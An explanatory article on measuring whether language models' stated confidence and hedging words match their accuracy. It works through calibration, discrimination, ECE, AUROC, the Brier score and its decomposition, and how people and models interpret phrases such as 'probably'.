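# Do language models' expressions of uncertainty match their accuracy, and how can this be measured in free-form answers?

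## What does it mean for stated confidence to match accuracy?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can express different levels of confidence in the same answer. If asked when the Suez Canal opened, it might answer flatly, "The Suez Canal opened in 1869." It might add a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim, as in "The Suez Canal probably opened in 1869." Or it might give a number, as in "1869, and I am 70% sure." All three answers give the correct date, but they differ in stated confidence, which is how much certainty the answer expresses. A reader deciding whether to look the date up has little else to go by.

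In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine a doctor reading a case report written by a language model. If the report states without qualification that the patient has Condition A and is wrong, the doctor treats the wrong condition. If it gives A a 60% probability and lists B and C as possibilities, the doctor can consider the chance of error when choosing a treatment. But the percentage only helps if it matches the model's accuracy, which can be tested by collecting many answers given with 60% confidence and checking whether about 60% of them are right.

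Percentages are easier to check against accuracy than words, because someone must first decide what probability a word like "probably" expresses. The standard measures all take stated confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the plain version: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. In symbols, let C be the stated confidence, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if

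P(Y = 1 | C = p) = p, for every value p that the model uses.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a model can be calibrated on one set of questions and not on another. A single answer can refute a stated confidence of 100% or 0%, but nothing in between. A stated 70% for the Suez date, for example, is compatible with the date being right or wrong. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 45 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy across the whole set. But if 25 of the questions were arithmetic, all answered correctly, and 25 were history, with 20 correct, then the model was underconfident in arithmetic and overconfident in history, and the two errors cancelled out.

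The definition also compares confidence with the facts, and not with the model's own certainty, its intrinsic confidence, which is a different target.

Three imaginary models make the rest easier to follow. Each answers the same 100 questions and gets 60 right.

- Model A says 60% every time.
- Model B says 90% on 50 answers, 45 of them right, and 30% on the other 50, 15 of them right.
- Model C sorts its answers exactly as B does, with the same 45 and 15 right, but says 95% on the better half and 80% on the worse half.

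A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's confidence helps a reader guess which 40 answers are wrong. This ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a case just like A to show that calibration does not imply discrimination.

The difference matters when a reader uses stated confidence to decide which answers to accept. A reader who keeps only B's 90% answers cuts the error rate from 40% to 10% and gives up 15 of the 60 right answers. With A, the reader can only accept all the answers or none. Model C allows the same selection as B, but only if the reader has learned that its 80% answers are right 30% of the time. A reader who trusts C's stated confidence and accepts everything above 75% accepts all 100 answers, including the wrong ones.

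C's fault is easier to fix than A's. Replacing C's 95% labels with 90% and its 80% labels with 30% turns it into model B. Relabelling can't do the same for A, because A gives every answer the same label, so its labels don't distinguish more reliable answers from less reliable ones.

### Where the question came from

Weather forecasters studied whether stated confidence matches accuracy before researchers asked the same question about conversational programs. Glenn Brier proposed his score for probability forecasts in 1950, and meteorologists worked out much of the theory that people now apply to language models.

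In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) asked BlenderBot, a chatbot built for small talk, trivia questions without giving it reference material. Human annotators judged whether each reply was correct and whether it admitted ignorance, expressed doubt or sounded confident. BlenderBot got about 5% of the questions right. It sounded confident in 29% of its replies, but only 14% of those confident replies were correct, so its stated confidence did not match its accuracy.

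The researchers then trained a small network to predict from BlenderBot's internal states whether a reply was correct, and used the prediction to decide whether the chatbot should reword the reply confidently or doubtfully. On 3,793 test questions, the number of confident replies fell from 1,062 to 72, and the share of them that were right rose to 38.9%. Overall accuracy barely changed, so most of the right answers now expressed doubt too, which is hard to avoid with a chatbot that is wrong 19 times out of 20. The remaining confident replies were still overconfident on any ordinary reading of their wording, since most of them were wrong.

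In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to write its confidence in each answer as a percentage or as one of five levels. They trained only the stated confidence and left the answers unchanged. They used a suite of 21 types of arithmetic problem, and labelled each training answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type. They acknowledge that this is crude. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" gets a low label because GPT-3 was bad at two-digit multiplication in general. After training the model on about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples, they tested it on other problems, including questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208.

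The trained model's confidence carried over moderately well, but it was too low on the questions with several answers. These were easier than the training problems (GPT-3's median accuracy was 65%, compared with 21%), and the model had learned confidence levels suited to the harder ones.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Researchers plot calibration on a reliability diagram. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plot one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

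Model A's diagram has a single point at (0.6, 0.6). Model B's has two points, (0.3, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.9), both on the diagonal. Model C's has one point slightly below the diagonal at (0.95, 0.9) and another far below it at (0.8, 0.3). Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent three answers or three thousand. They therefore print a histogram of the confidences above each diagram.

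Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and confₘ is their average confidence. The sum is 0 for models A and B. For model C it is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.30 − 0.80| = 0.025 + 0.25 = 0.275.

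ECE is easy to read, which probably explains why nearly every paper reports it, but on its own it can be badly misleading. A and B both have an ECE of zero, so a model can get a perfect score by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. When accuracy is high, a constant confidence can score well even if it doesn't match the average accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always claims 100% confidence has an ECE of only 0.05. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges this weakness but still reports ECE as the standard baseline.

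ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because it uses the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy. In an example from *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), a released model's documentation reported an ECE of 0.213 in a way that read as a warning about overconfidence. The follow-up study found almost the same ECE, but the model's average confidence was 0.553 and its accuracy was 0.767. The model was underconfident throughout, so its confidence needed to be raised rather than lowered.

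### AUROC

Discrimination needs its own measure, and the usual one is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a name that comes from signal detection). It has a simple meaning. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(C_right > C_wrong) + ½ · P(C_right = C_wrong)

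A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so it gets exactly 0.5.

To calculate model B's AUROC, we compare all 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 30%. Another 750 pairs are ties, which count as half, adding 375. The AUROC is therefore 1,950 out of 2,400, or 0.81. Model C also gets 0.81, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences and C's order is the same as B's. C's AUROC would still be 0.81 if its two confidence levels were 99% and 98%, so AUROC doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy.

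Answers are also easier to rank by how likely they are to be correct when a test mixes very easy and very hard questions than when the difficulty is uniform, because a rough sense of which questions are hard is enough to get most of the ranking right. Mielke and colleagues found something similar with BlenderBot: a predictor of correctness given only the question was almost as reliable as one also given the chatbot's answer.

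An AUROC of 0.81 is within the range of 0.70 to 0.85 where, according to Yona and colleagues, most published values for factual questions fall. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the errors down to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28% of them. The model lost these right answers despite its good calibration because its confidence did not reliably separate them from the wrong ones.

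### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Model A is off by 0.4 on its 60 right answers and by 0.6 on its 40 wrong ones, so its score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The same arithmetic gives 0.15 for B and 0.276 for C.

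The order may come as a surprise. C does worse than A, although C can tell good answers from bad and A cannot.

The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose a model's answer has a true probability q of being right, and the model states p. What should p be, if the model is to get the best score on average? For the Brier score, two lines settle it:

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

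The term q(1 − q) does not depend on p, and the term (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when p = q. Any stated probability other than the true one therefore does worse on average.

A scoring rule is proper if no stated probability has a better expected score than the true probability. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) defines this using the expected score for stating p when the true probability is q, minus the expected score for stating q. When lower scores are better, the rule is proper if this difference is never negative, and strictly proper if it is also zero only when p equals q. For the Brier score the difference is (p − q)², so the rule is strictly proper.

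Some reasonable-looking scores don't reward accurate confidence. One example is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, rather than the squared difference. If the probability of being correct is q = 0.6 and the stated confidence is p, the expected difference is 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.6 − 0.2p. This falls as p rises, so claiming 100% gives the best expected score. A model trained on this score would learn to state 100% confidence whenever it estimated that its answer was more likely right than wrong.

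ECE is not a proper scoring rule either, as Lin and colleagues note of the close variant they use, but it fails in a different way. Suppose half of model B's answers have a 90% chance of being correct, half have a 30% chance, and the model can distinguish the two groups. Its ECE is zero whether it states those probabilities or states 60% for every answer, so ECE does not penalize it for discarding the information. Its Brier score would worsen from 0.15 to 0.24.

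The logarithmic score is the most common of the other strictly proper rules, and Band and colleagues use it in training. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be true. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score but an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

### Splitting the Brier score

C's Brier score of 0.276 is worse than A's, but the score alone doesn't show whether the cause is calibration, discrimination or hard questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into parts that measure these separately. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of people learning to judge probabilities from a medical image classifier, gives the derivation line by line, which requires little beyond the identity above.

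Group the answers by stated confidence. In a given group let p be the confidence, q the share that is right, and w the group's share of all answers. By the identity, the group's average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaging over the groups gives

Brier = Σ w(p − q)² + Σ w·q(1 − q)

The second sum is the variation in right and wrong that remains inside the groups. It equals the total variation minus the variation between groups. Writing ȳ for overall accuracy:

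Brier = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The terms are, in order, reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration error, so lower values are better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of the groups departs from overall accuracy, and higher values are better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, and it equals the score of a model that always states its average accuracy, as A does.

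| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.275 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.126 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.276 |

Model C has the same resolution as model B, but its reliability term, which measures miscalibration, is larger than its resolution. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses this comparison to test whether a forecast is useful. The resolution should exceed the reliability term, or equivalently, the Brier score should be lower than the uncertainty term. Model C fails this test, so a constant forecast of 60% would get a better Brier score than its stated confidence taken literally.

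*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) shows the contrast between A and B in real models. It compares two sources of confidence in a family of small open models, on 842 questions of which the models got 28% right. One source was stated confidence, given as one of five labels from certainty to "no idea". The other was agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The adjusted stated confidences stayed close to the models' average accuracy, much like model A's constant 60%, and selecting by ECE alone would have meant picking the less informative signal.

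Lin and colleagues' results include a similar case. On multiplication and division, the trained GPT-3 had more than twice the calibration error of a constant guess (0.190 against 0.085), but their Brier scores were almost equal (0.155 and 0.153). A constant guess has no resolution, so the trained model's varying confidence must have had enough resolution to offset nearly all of its worse calibration.

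The split is exact when every answer in a group has the same stated confidence, but leaves a small remainder when the groups are bins that cover a range. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, the remainder was at most about 0.002. Resolution also doesn't show whether the more confident answers are the more accurate ones. If model B swapped its two labels, saying 30% on its more accurate group of answers and 90% on its less accurate group, resolution would stay at 0.09, while the AUROC would fall to 0.19 and the reliability term would rise to 0.36.

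The overall Brier score has a weakness for comparing models because its uncertainty term depends on the outcomes being predicted. Two weather forecasters predicting rain for the same days share the same term, but a model stating its confidence is predicting whether its own answers are right, so the term changes with the model's accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always says 95% has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than B's 0.15, even though it has no more discrimination than A. One remedy is to divide the score by the uncertainty term and subtract the result from 1. The 95% model then gets 0, as A does, while B gets 0.375 and C gets about −0.15.

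Even two models with equal accuracy, perfect calibration and identical Brier scores can suit different decisions, so no single number can rank them for every purpose. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* constructs such a pair for a condition present in half of all cases. One system assigns a probability of 50% to two thirds of the cases and is certain, and correct, on the rest. The other assigns about 21% to half the cases and about 79% to the other half. Both have a resolution of 1/12. A clinician who intervenes whenever the probability exceeds 25% does better with the system that is sometimes certain, while one who uses a threshold of 50% does better with the other.

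### Bins, sample size and round percentages

Another problem with ECE is that its value depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Suppose model B's answers are relabelled so that the better half carries 60% confidence and the worse half 55%. Answers at 60% are right 90% of the time, and answers at 55% are right 30% of the time. With 20 bins of equal width, the two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.275, the same as model C's. With ten bins, both groups fall into the bin from 50% to 60%, which has an average confidence of 57.5% and an accuracy of 60%. The ECE drops to 0.025 because underconfidence in one half cancels overconfidence in the other.

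Errors can cancel this way only if they go in opposite directions. If the bins are all overconfident or all underconfident, ECE equals the gap between average confidence and accuracy, however the bins are drawn. For model C, that gap is 0.875 − 0.6 = 0.275. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* found the same thing for its underconfident model, where four different binnings all gave an ECE of 0.214.

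More bins reduce the cancelling but add noise. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of being right on every question. On 100 new questions, its number of correct answers will typically differ from 60 by about four, so its measured ECE will average around 0.04 even though its calibration is perfect. Now suppose its confidence varies slightly around 60%, so that an analyst can split the 100 answers into ten bins of ten. Each bin's accuracy varies much more, and because the formula takes absolute values, the gaps cannot offset one another. The average ECE rises to about 0.12.

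Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulation to measure the bias in estimates of calibration error. They built artificial data from a perfectly calibrated image classifier, drew 200 predictions at a time, and computed the error with the usual 15 bins of equal width, repeating this a million times. The estimates were consistently well above the true error of zero. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which are the ones researchers hope to recognise. The best number of bins grew with the sample size, and bins with equal numbers of answers gave less bias than bins of equal width. For each of ten image classifiers, the researchers also checked which of three correction methods they would select under each measure. The usual measure led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers,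 and a version they designed, which sets the number of bins from the data, did so for seven.

Most of this work concerned image classifiers, whose confidences vary smoothly. Language models write their confidence as text and tend to use round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a confidence from 0 to 100 on exam questions, arithmetic and common misconceptions. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in three smaller models on mathematics problems, with fewer than 5% of responses below 0.5.

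Bunched confidence values make the problem with ECE worse. Most bins are empty or nearly empty, so two or three determine the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. That gap alone would contribute about 0.14 to an ECE, and Dai and Wang report 0.15 for the model overall. The rarer values could show whether the model's confidence falls when it is more likely to be wrong, but accuracy estimates for them are noisy because they are based on few answers.

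Round numbers also tend to fall exactly on bin edges. In the relabelled example, 60% shares a bin with 55% only if each bin includes its upper edge, as in the formula of Guo and colleagues. If each bin includes its lower edge instead, 60% moves into the next bin, and the ten-bin ECE rises from 0.025 to 0.275 even though the model hasn't changed.

With so few distinct values, an analyst can group answers by the exact number stated instead of binning them. This removes the problem of bin edges, but small groups are still noisy. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes replacing the histogram with a curve from confidence to accuracy, fitted with an ordinary classification algorithm. The Brier score and the AUROC need no bins, but bunching still limits the AUROC because a right answer and a wrong answer that both carry 100% confidence are tied.

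## What probability does a phrase such as “probably” express?

Researchers must assign a probability to a hedge such as "probably" before they can compare it with accuracy, but people disagree on what that probability should be.

### How differently people read the same phrase

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official and his colleagues had read it as much lower. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the other board members the same question. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

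Kent's remedy was a chart that gave each of five phrases a probability and a margin, with other expressions listed as synonyms. He had first tried 11 levels, but decided that neither the evidence nor the words justified such fine distinctions. Even the shorter chart was slightly inconsistent, because it listed "unlikely" as a synonym of "probably not", at 30%, while Kent put "unlikely" at about 25% in his note to readers.

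More than 50 years later, Fagen-Ulmschneider (2019), in *Perception of Probability Words*, asked 123 people, mostly undergraduates, what probability they attached to 17 phrases. Here are some of their answers beside Kent's numbers:

| Phrase | Kent's chart | Survey median | Middle half of survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% (87–99) | 95% | 90–98% |
| Highly likely | 93% (87–99) | 90% | 80–95% |
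| We believe | 75% (63–87) | 75% | 65–85% |
| Probable | 75% (63–87) | 70% | 60–75% |
| About even | 50% (40–60) | 50% | 50–50% |
| Unlikely | 30% (20–40) | 20% | 10–30% |
| Improbable | 30% (20–40) | 10% | 5–22.5% |

The medians are mostly close to Kent's numbers, but individual readers' estimates vary widely. At least a quarter of readers put "unlikely" at 10% or less, and at least a quarter put it at 30% or more.

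The psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten studied this variation in the 1980s. They had people rank phrases on several occasions, and found that each person's order stayed roughly the same but differed from other people's. In later experiments, Wallsten and colleagues showed people two-coloured spinners and asked how well a phrase described the chance of landing on one of the colours. A phrase typically fitted a range of probabilities, some better than others, and the range differed from person to person.

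In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) measured how much people disagree about the meaning of 14 phrases from Wallsten's work. They showed 94 people sentences in which a named speaker believes it is, for example, "likely" that something is true, and asked what probability the speaker had in mind, in steps of five percentage points. Readers could not check the statements, such as whether the speaker's boss has two pets, so their own knowledge would not affect their answers. Someone who always gave the most popular number for each phrase would match a randomly chosen participant only 27.6% of the time. The average participant did so 17.6% of the time.

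Earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues found that people also interpret the same phrase differently depending on how common the event is and how serious it would be.

### Giving each phrase a fixed number

The simplest way to score a hedge is to look up its probability in a table. A table of survey medians matches the typical respondent's interpretation by construction, but one drawn up by experts may not match how its readers interpret the phrases. Fagen-Ulmschneider describes a study in which 23 NATO officers assigned probabilities to sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia." The officers knew Kent's scale, but their answers didn't follow it.

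Tables that assign probabilities to these phrases also conflict with one another. In a declassified CIA text, Kent compares his chart with the vocabulary of another intelligence project. The project's "highly probable" corresponded to his "probable", and its "probable" to his "chances better than even".

That difference is enough to change how a model is judged. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, calling 40 of them "highly probable" and 60 "probable". Kent's chart lists "highly probable" as a synonym of "almost certain", at 93%. For "chances better than even", this example uses 60%, the median for "better than even" in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey.

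| Phrase | Answers | Right | Kent's chart | Other project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly probable | 40 | 30 (75%) | 93% | 75% |
| Probable | 60 | 36 (60%) | 75% | 60% |

With the other project's numbers, the ECE is zero. With Kent's, it is 0.4 × 0.18 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.162, all from overconfidence. Kent's numbers also raise the Brier score from 0.219 to 0.245, which is worse than the 0.224 the model would get by saying 66% every time. Neither table is wrong, but the same answers would mislead only a reader who shares Kent's usage. The AUROC is 0.58 in both cases because both tables put the two phrases in the same order. When confidence is stated in words, results about discrimination therefore depend less on the choice of table than results about calibration do.

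Researchers can also fill in the table by learning a number for each phrase from a small set of the model's own answers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists this as one of the common strategies. If the answers a model calls "probable" are right 60% of the time, for example, the phrase gets 60%. This helps someone filter the model's answers, but it can't show whether the wording misleads readers. A model that was right only 20% of the time when it said "almost certainly" would look calibrated, because the table would give that phrase 20%.

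### Asking a judge model

A table of phrases and their probabilities has no entry for "if memory serves" or "I have a vague notion that". A judge model, a language model that rates another model's answers, can assign a probability to any wording.

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) used Google's Gemini Ultra as a judge to rate decisiveness, the probability a reader would give a claim based only on its wording. Given a question, an answer and a few worked examples, the judge extracted the claim from the answer and scored it from 0 to 1. To check the scores, the researchers rewrote each of 100 model answers to include a known hedge, then compared the judge's average for each hedge with the middle half of the answers in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey. The two generally agreed. This is a fairly easy test, because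 it uses standard phrases and because averages can hide errors on individual answers.

Belem and colleagues compared models with people more directly by giving ten models the same task as their human participants. Seven of the ten matched the human answers better than individual people did. GPT-4 matched a randomly chosen person's answer 24% of the time and Gemini 25%, close to the ceiling of 27.6%. Two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, differed from the average human interpretation by more than 20 points.

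But the models did worse when the statements were general knowledge, such as the capital of Peru. The models were still asked what the speaker believed, so whether the statement was true should not have mattered. The six best models gave numbers that averaged 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones with the same hedge. For "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

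This bias is a serious problem for measuring calibration. If a model attaches "possibly" to every answer, a judge with knowledge of the facts may still give the right answers higher scores. The hedges will then appear to separate right answers from wrong ones, even though they carry no information. Researchers often instruct judges to ignore their own knowledge, but the models Belem and colleagues tested showed the bias even though they were asked only about the speaker's belief.

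### Training a model on human ratings

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected ratings of whole sentences. They had four language models answer 200 factual questions at several levels of confidence, then paid crowd workers to rate how confident 10,000 of these sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. Each sentence received five ratings. After screening, they kept 1,622 sentences as a test set and treated each sentence's average rating as the correct value. They also trained a small language model on other rated sentences to predict this average.

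The small trained model's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) was about 7 points. GPT-5 was off by about 14 points when simply asked for a confidence score, and by about 17 with the decisiveness instructions from Yona and colleagues. The trained model also scored a set of answers in about a second, while GPT-5 took more than ten minutes on the same set.

The comparison favours the trained model. Its training and test sentences came from the same pool, written by the same four models. The researchers also removed much of the human disagreement by discarding ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for the intended confidence level, which left 12,762 of the original 50,000.

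Refusals may also explain part of GPT-5's error. Tao and colleagues told their raters to score a refusal as 0, while under the decisiveness instructions it scores 1. The test set has only 11 refusals, but if those scores went into the comparison unchanged, they could account for up to 68 of the 278 points of mean squared error.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that an average rating is an imperfect target. They consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

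### Using a distribution instead of a single number

If readers interpret a phrase as a range of probabilities, that range can represent the phrase. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) model each phrase as a Beta distribution, a curve over probabilities from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. For example, they suggest Beta(2, 2) for "maybe". This curve peaks at 50% and falls away on both sides.

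Their version of ECE spreads each answer over many bins. An answer containing "maybe" counts mostly towards the bins near 50% and a little towards those near 20% or 80%. The rest of the calculation is the same as in ordinary ECE.

This changes what counts as perfect calibration. Take a model that says "maybe" every time and is right half the time. With a fixed value of 50% for "maybe", its ECE is zero. With Beta(2, 2), accuracy is 50% in every bin, but the confidence ranges from 0 to 1, so the error is

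∫ |0.5 − s| · 6s(1 − s) ds = 0.1875

where s is the confidence and 6s(1 − s) is the height of the curve. In effect, the measure treats a vague word as partly miscalibrated, because some readers will take "maybe" to mean 30% and others 70%. That seems fair if the aim is to inform each reader, but it means that these scores aren't comparable with ordinary ECE.

Wang and colleagues fit their curves to a survey of radiologists and to social media polls, so the curves describe those respondents. The fit doesn't show how well the curves predict other readers' interpretations.

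*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fits a Beta distribution to a whole statement, so the distribution reflects all the hedges together. The mean, α/(α + β), is the typical reading, and a larger α + β means closer agreement among readers. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) both have a mean of 70%, but the standard deviation is about 14 percentage points for Beta(7, 3) and 5 for Beta(70, 30).

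To estimate the distribution, they have three small open models rate each statement three times. On Tao and colleagues' test set, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings, helped by instructions that gave the models a list of human-rated phrases from the same project. A correlation this high means the models put the statements in nearly the same order as people did, but their ratings could still be too high or too low, or vary less than people's do. Belem and colleagues found that models' readings of a phrase varied much less than people's, so a distribution based on models may be too narrow.

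### Do models use the phrases as people do?

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) gave 19 models 11 phrases, without any surrounding sentence, and asked what probability each phrase expresses. It compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models put the phrases in the same order as people did, and nearly all the models agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people. People's answers for "possible" cluster near zero and near 50%, so their average is misleading.

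Apart from the three fixed points, the models' numbers tended to be higher than people's. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, while the models' add up to about 96%. A patient who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" may therefore assume a lower risk than the model associates with the word, even if the model's estimate is accurate.

When also asked for an explanation, most models gave more stable answers, but a few were badly wrong. In one trial, the open model gpt-oss-20b rated "almost certain" at 1%, because it had estimated how often the text of the question would occur in ordinary writing. In a separate test that turned numbers into words and back, most models returned to roughly the same number, but four smaller ones did worse than they would have by always answering 50%.

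Models can also be tested on the reverse task, choosing a phrase to express a known probability. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of 100 probabilities, as if from a forecasting system, and had them pick one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average, measured from the middle of the range that experts assign to the chosen phrase. Most of the other models, many of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points, and the errors tended to overstate how likely the event was.

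The models also had to describe how firm each forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". All nine did poorly, mostly choosing "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" regardless of the data. GPT-5.4's score for using stronger phrases for higher values, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for firmness, or 0.57 under another definition of firmness. Telling the models the relevant quantities didn't help, so they seem to struggle with choosing the words rather than with the statistics.

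### Hard cases

The most important hard case is a claim with no hedge, because models often don't hedge unless asked to. Yeh and colleagues tell their judges to score such claims near 100. Human raters can be more cautious. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, raters gave an unhedged claim about where two people first met scores from 70 to 85. If a model's unhedged claims are right 78% of the time, they are calibrated by those ratings but overconfident by 22 points if an unhedged claim is taken to mean 100%.

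A table of probabilities for single phrases gives no rule for scoring a sentence with two hedges. In Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, the median is 75% for "we believe" and 70% for "probably". For "we believe it is probably 1869", taking the lower value gives 70%, while multiplying the two gives 52.5%. Neither rule is obviously right, since the second hedge may add doubt or merely repeat the first. Kent advised against doubled forms such as "it may be possible". The decisiveness instructions address combined hedges with examples, in which an answer with "I think" gets 0.8 and one that combines "I'm not really sure", "I think" and "may" gets 0.6.

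"It is unclear" and "I am unsure" can also express different things. Belem and colleagues cite research in which people took "I am almost certain" to be about the speaker's knowledge and "it is almost certain" to be about the event itself. Similarly, "It is unclear when the poet was born" makes a claim about the historical record that "I am unsure when the poet was born" does not, and that claim is false if a parish register gives the date. A judge that treats both as low confidence in a date will miss the difference. Yeh and colleagues partly account for this in their instructions, which give a high score to an answer that firmly points out a lack of information and a low score to other refusals.

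Finally, people may hedge to be polite. A doctor who is fairly sure a patient has cancer might say "it could be cancer" to soften the news, and a model that has learned from such writing may do the same. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues warn that their score may penalize sensible restraint, because it marks down models that never use the strongest phrases. They compared forecasts of cancer, floods and severe allergic reactions with lower-stakes ones about restaurants and the northern lights. The context affected the models' scores, but higher stakes didn't consistently raise or lower them, so tact alone probably doesn't explain the errors.

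## How well does stated confidence track accuracy on short questions?

On short questions, where each answer is right or wrong, language models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. The gap ranges from close to zero to more than 70 percentage points, and in some tests models were underconfident. Much of the variation comes from how hard the questions are and how researchers ask for confidence.

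### Ways of asking

A researcher can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage or choose from a list of phrases, or can give no instruction and look for hedges in the answer. The request can come before, with or after the answer. For example, in *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the letter of a multiple-choice answer together with a whole number from 0 to 100. They told the models that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options.

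Two earlier papers introduced many of the methods still in use. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that chat models could state useful confidence levels when asked, and that these were often closer to their accuracy than the probabilities the models computed for their own words. They also tried asking for several candidate answers, each with a probability. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) had models reason before stating their confidence and found that the models were often overconfident, though more capable ones tended to be less so.

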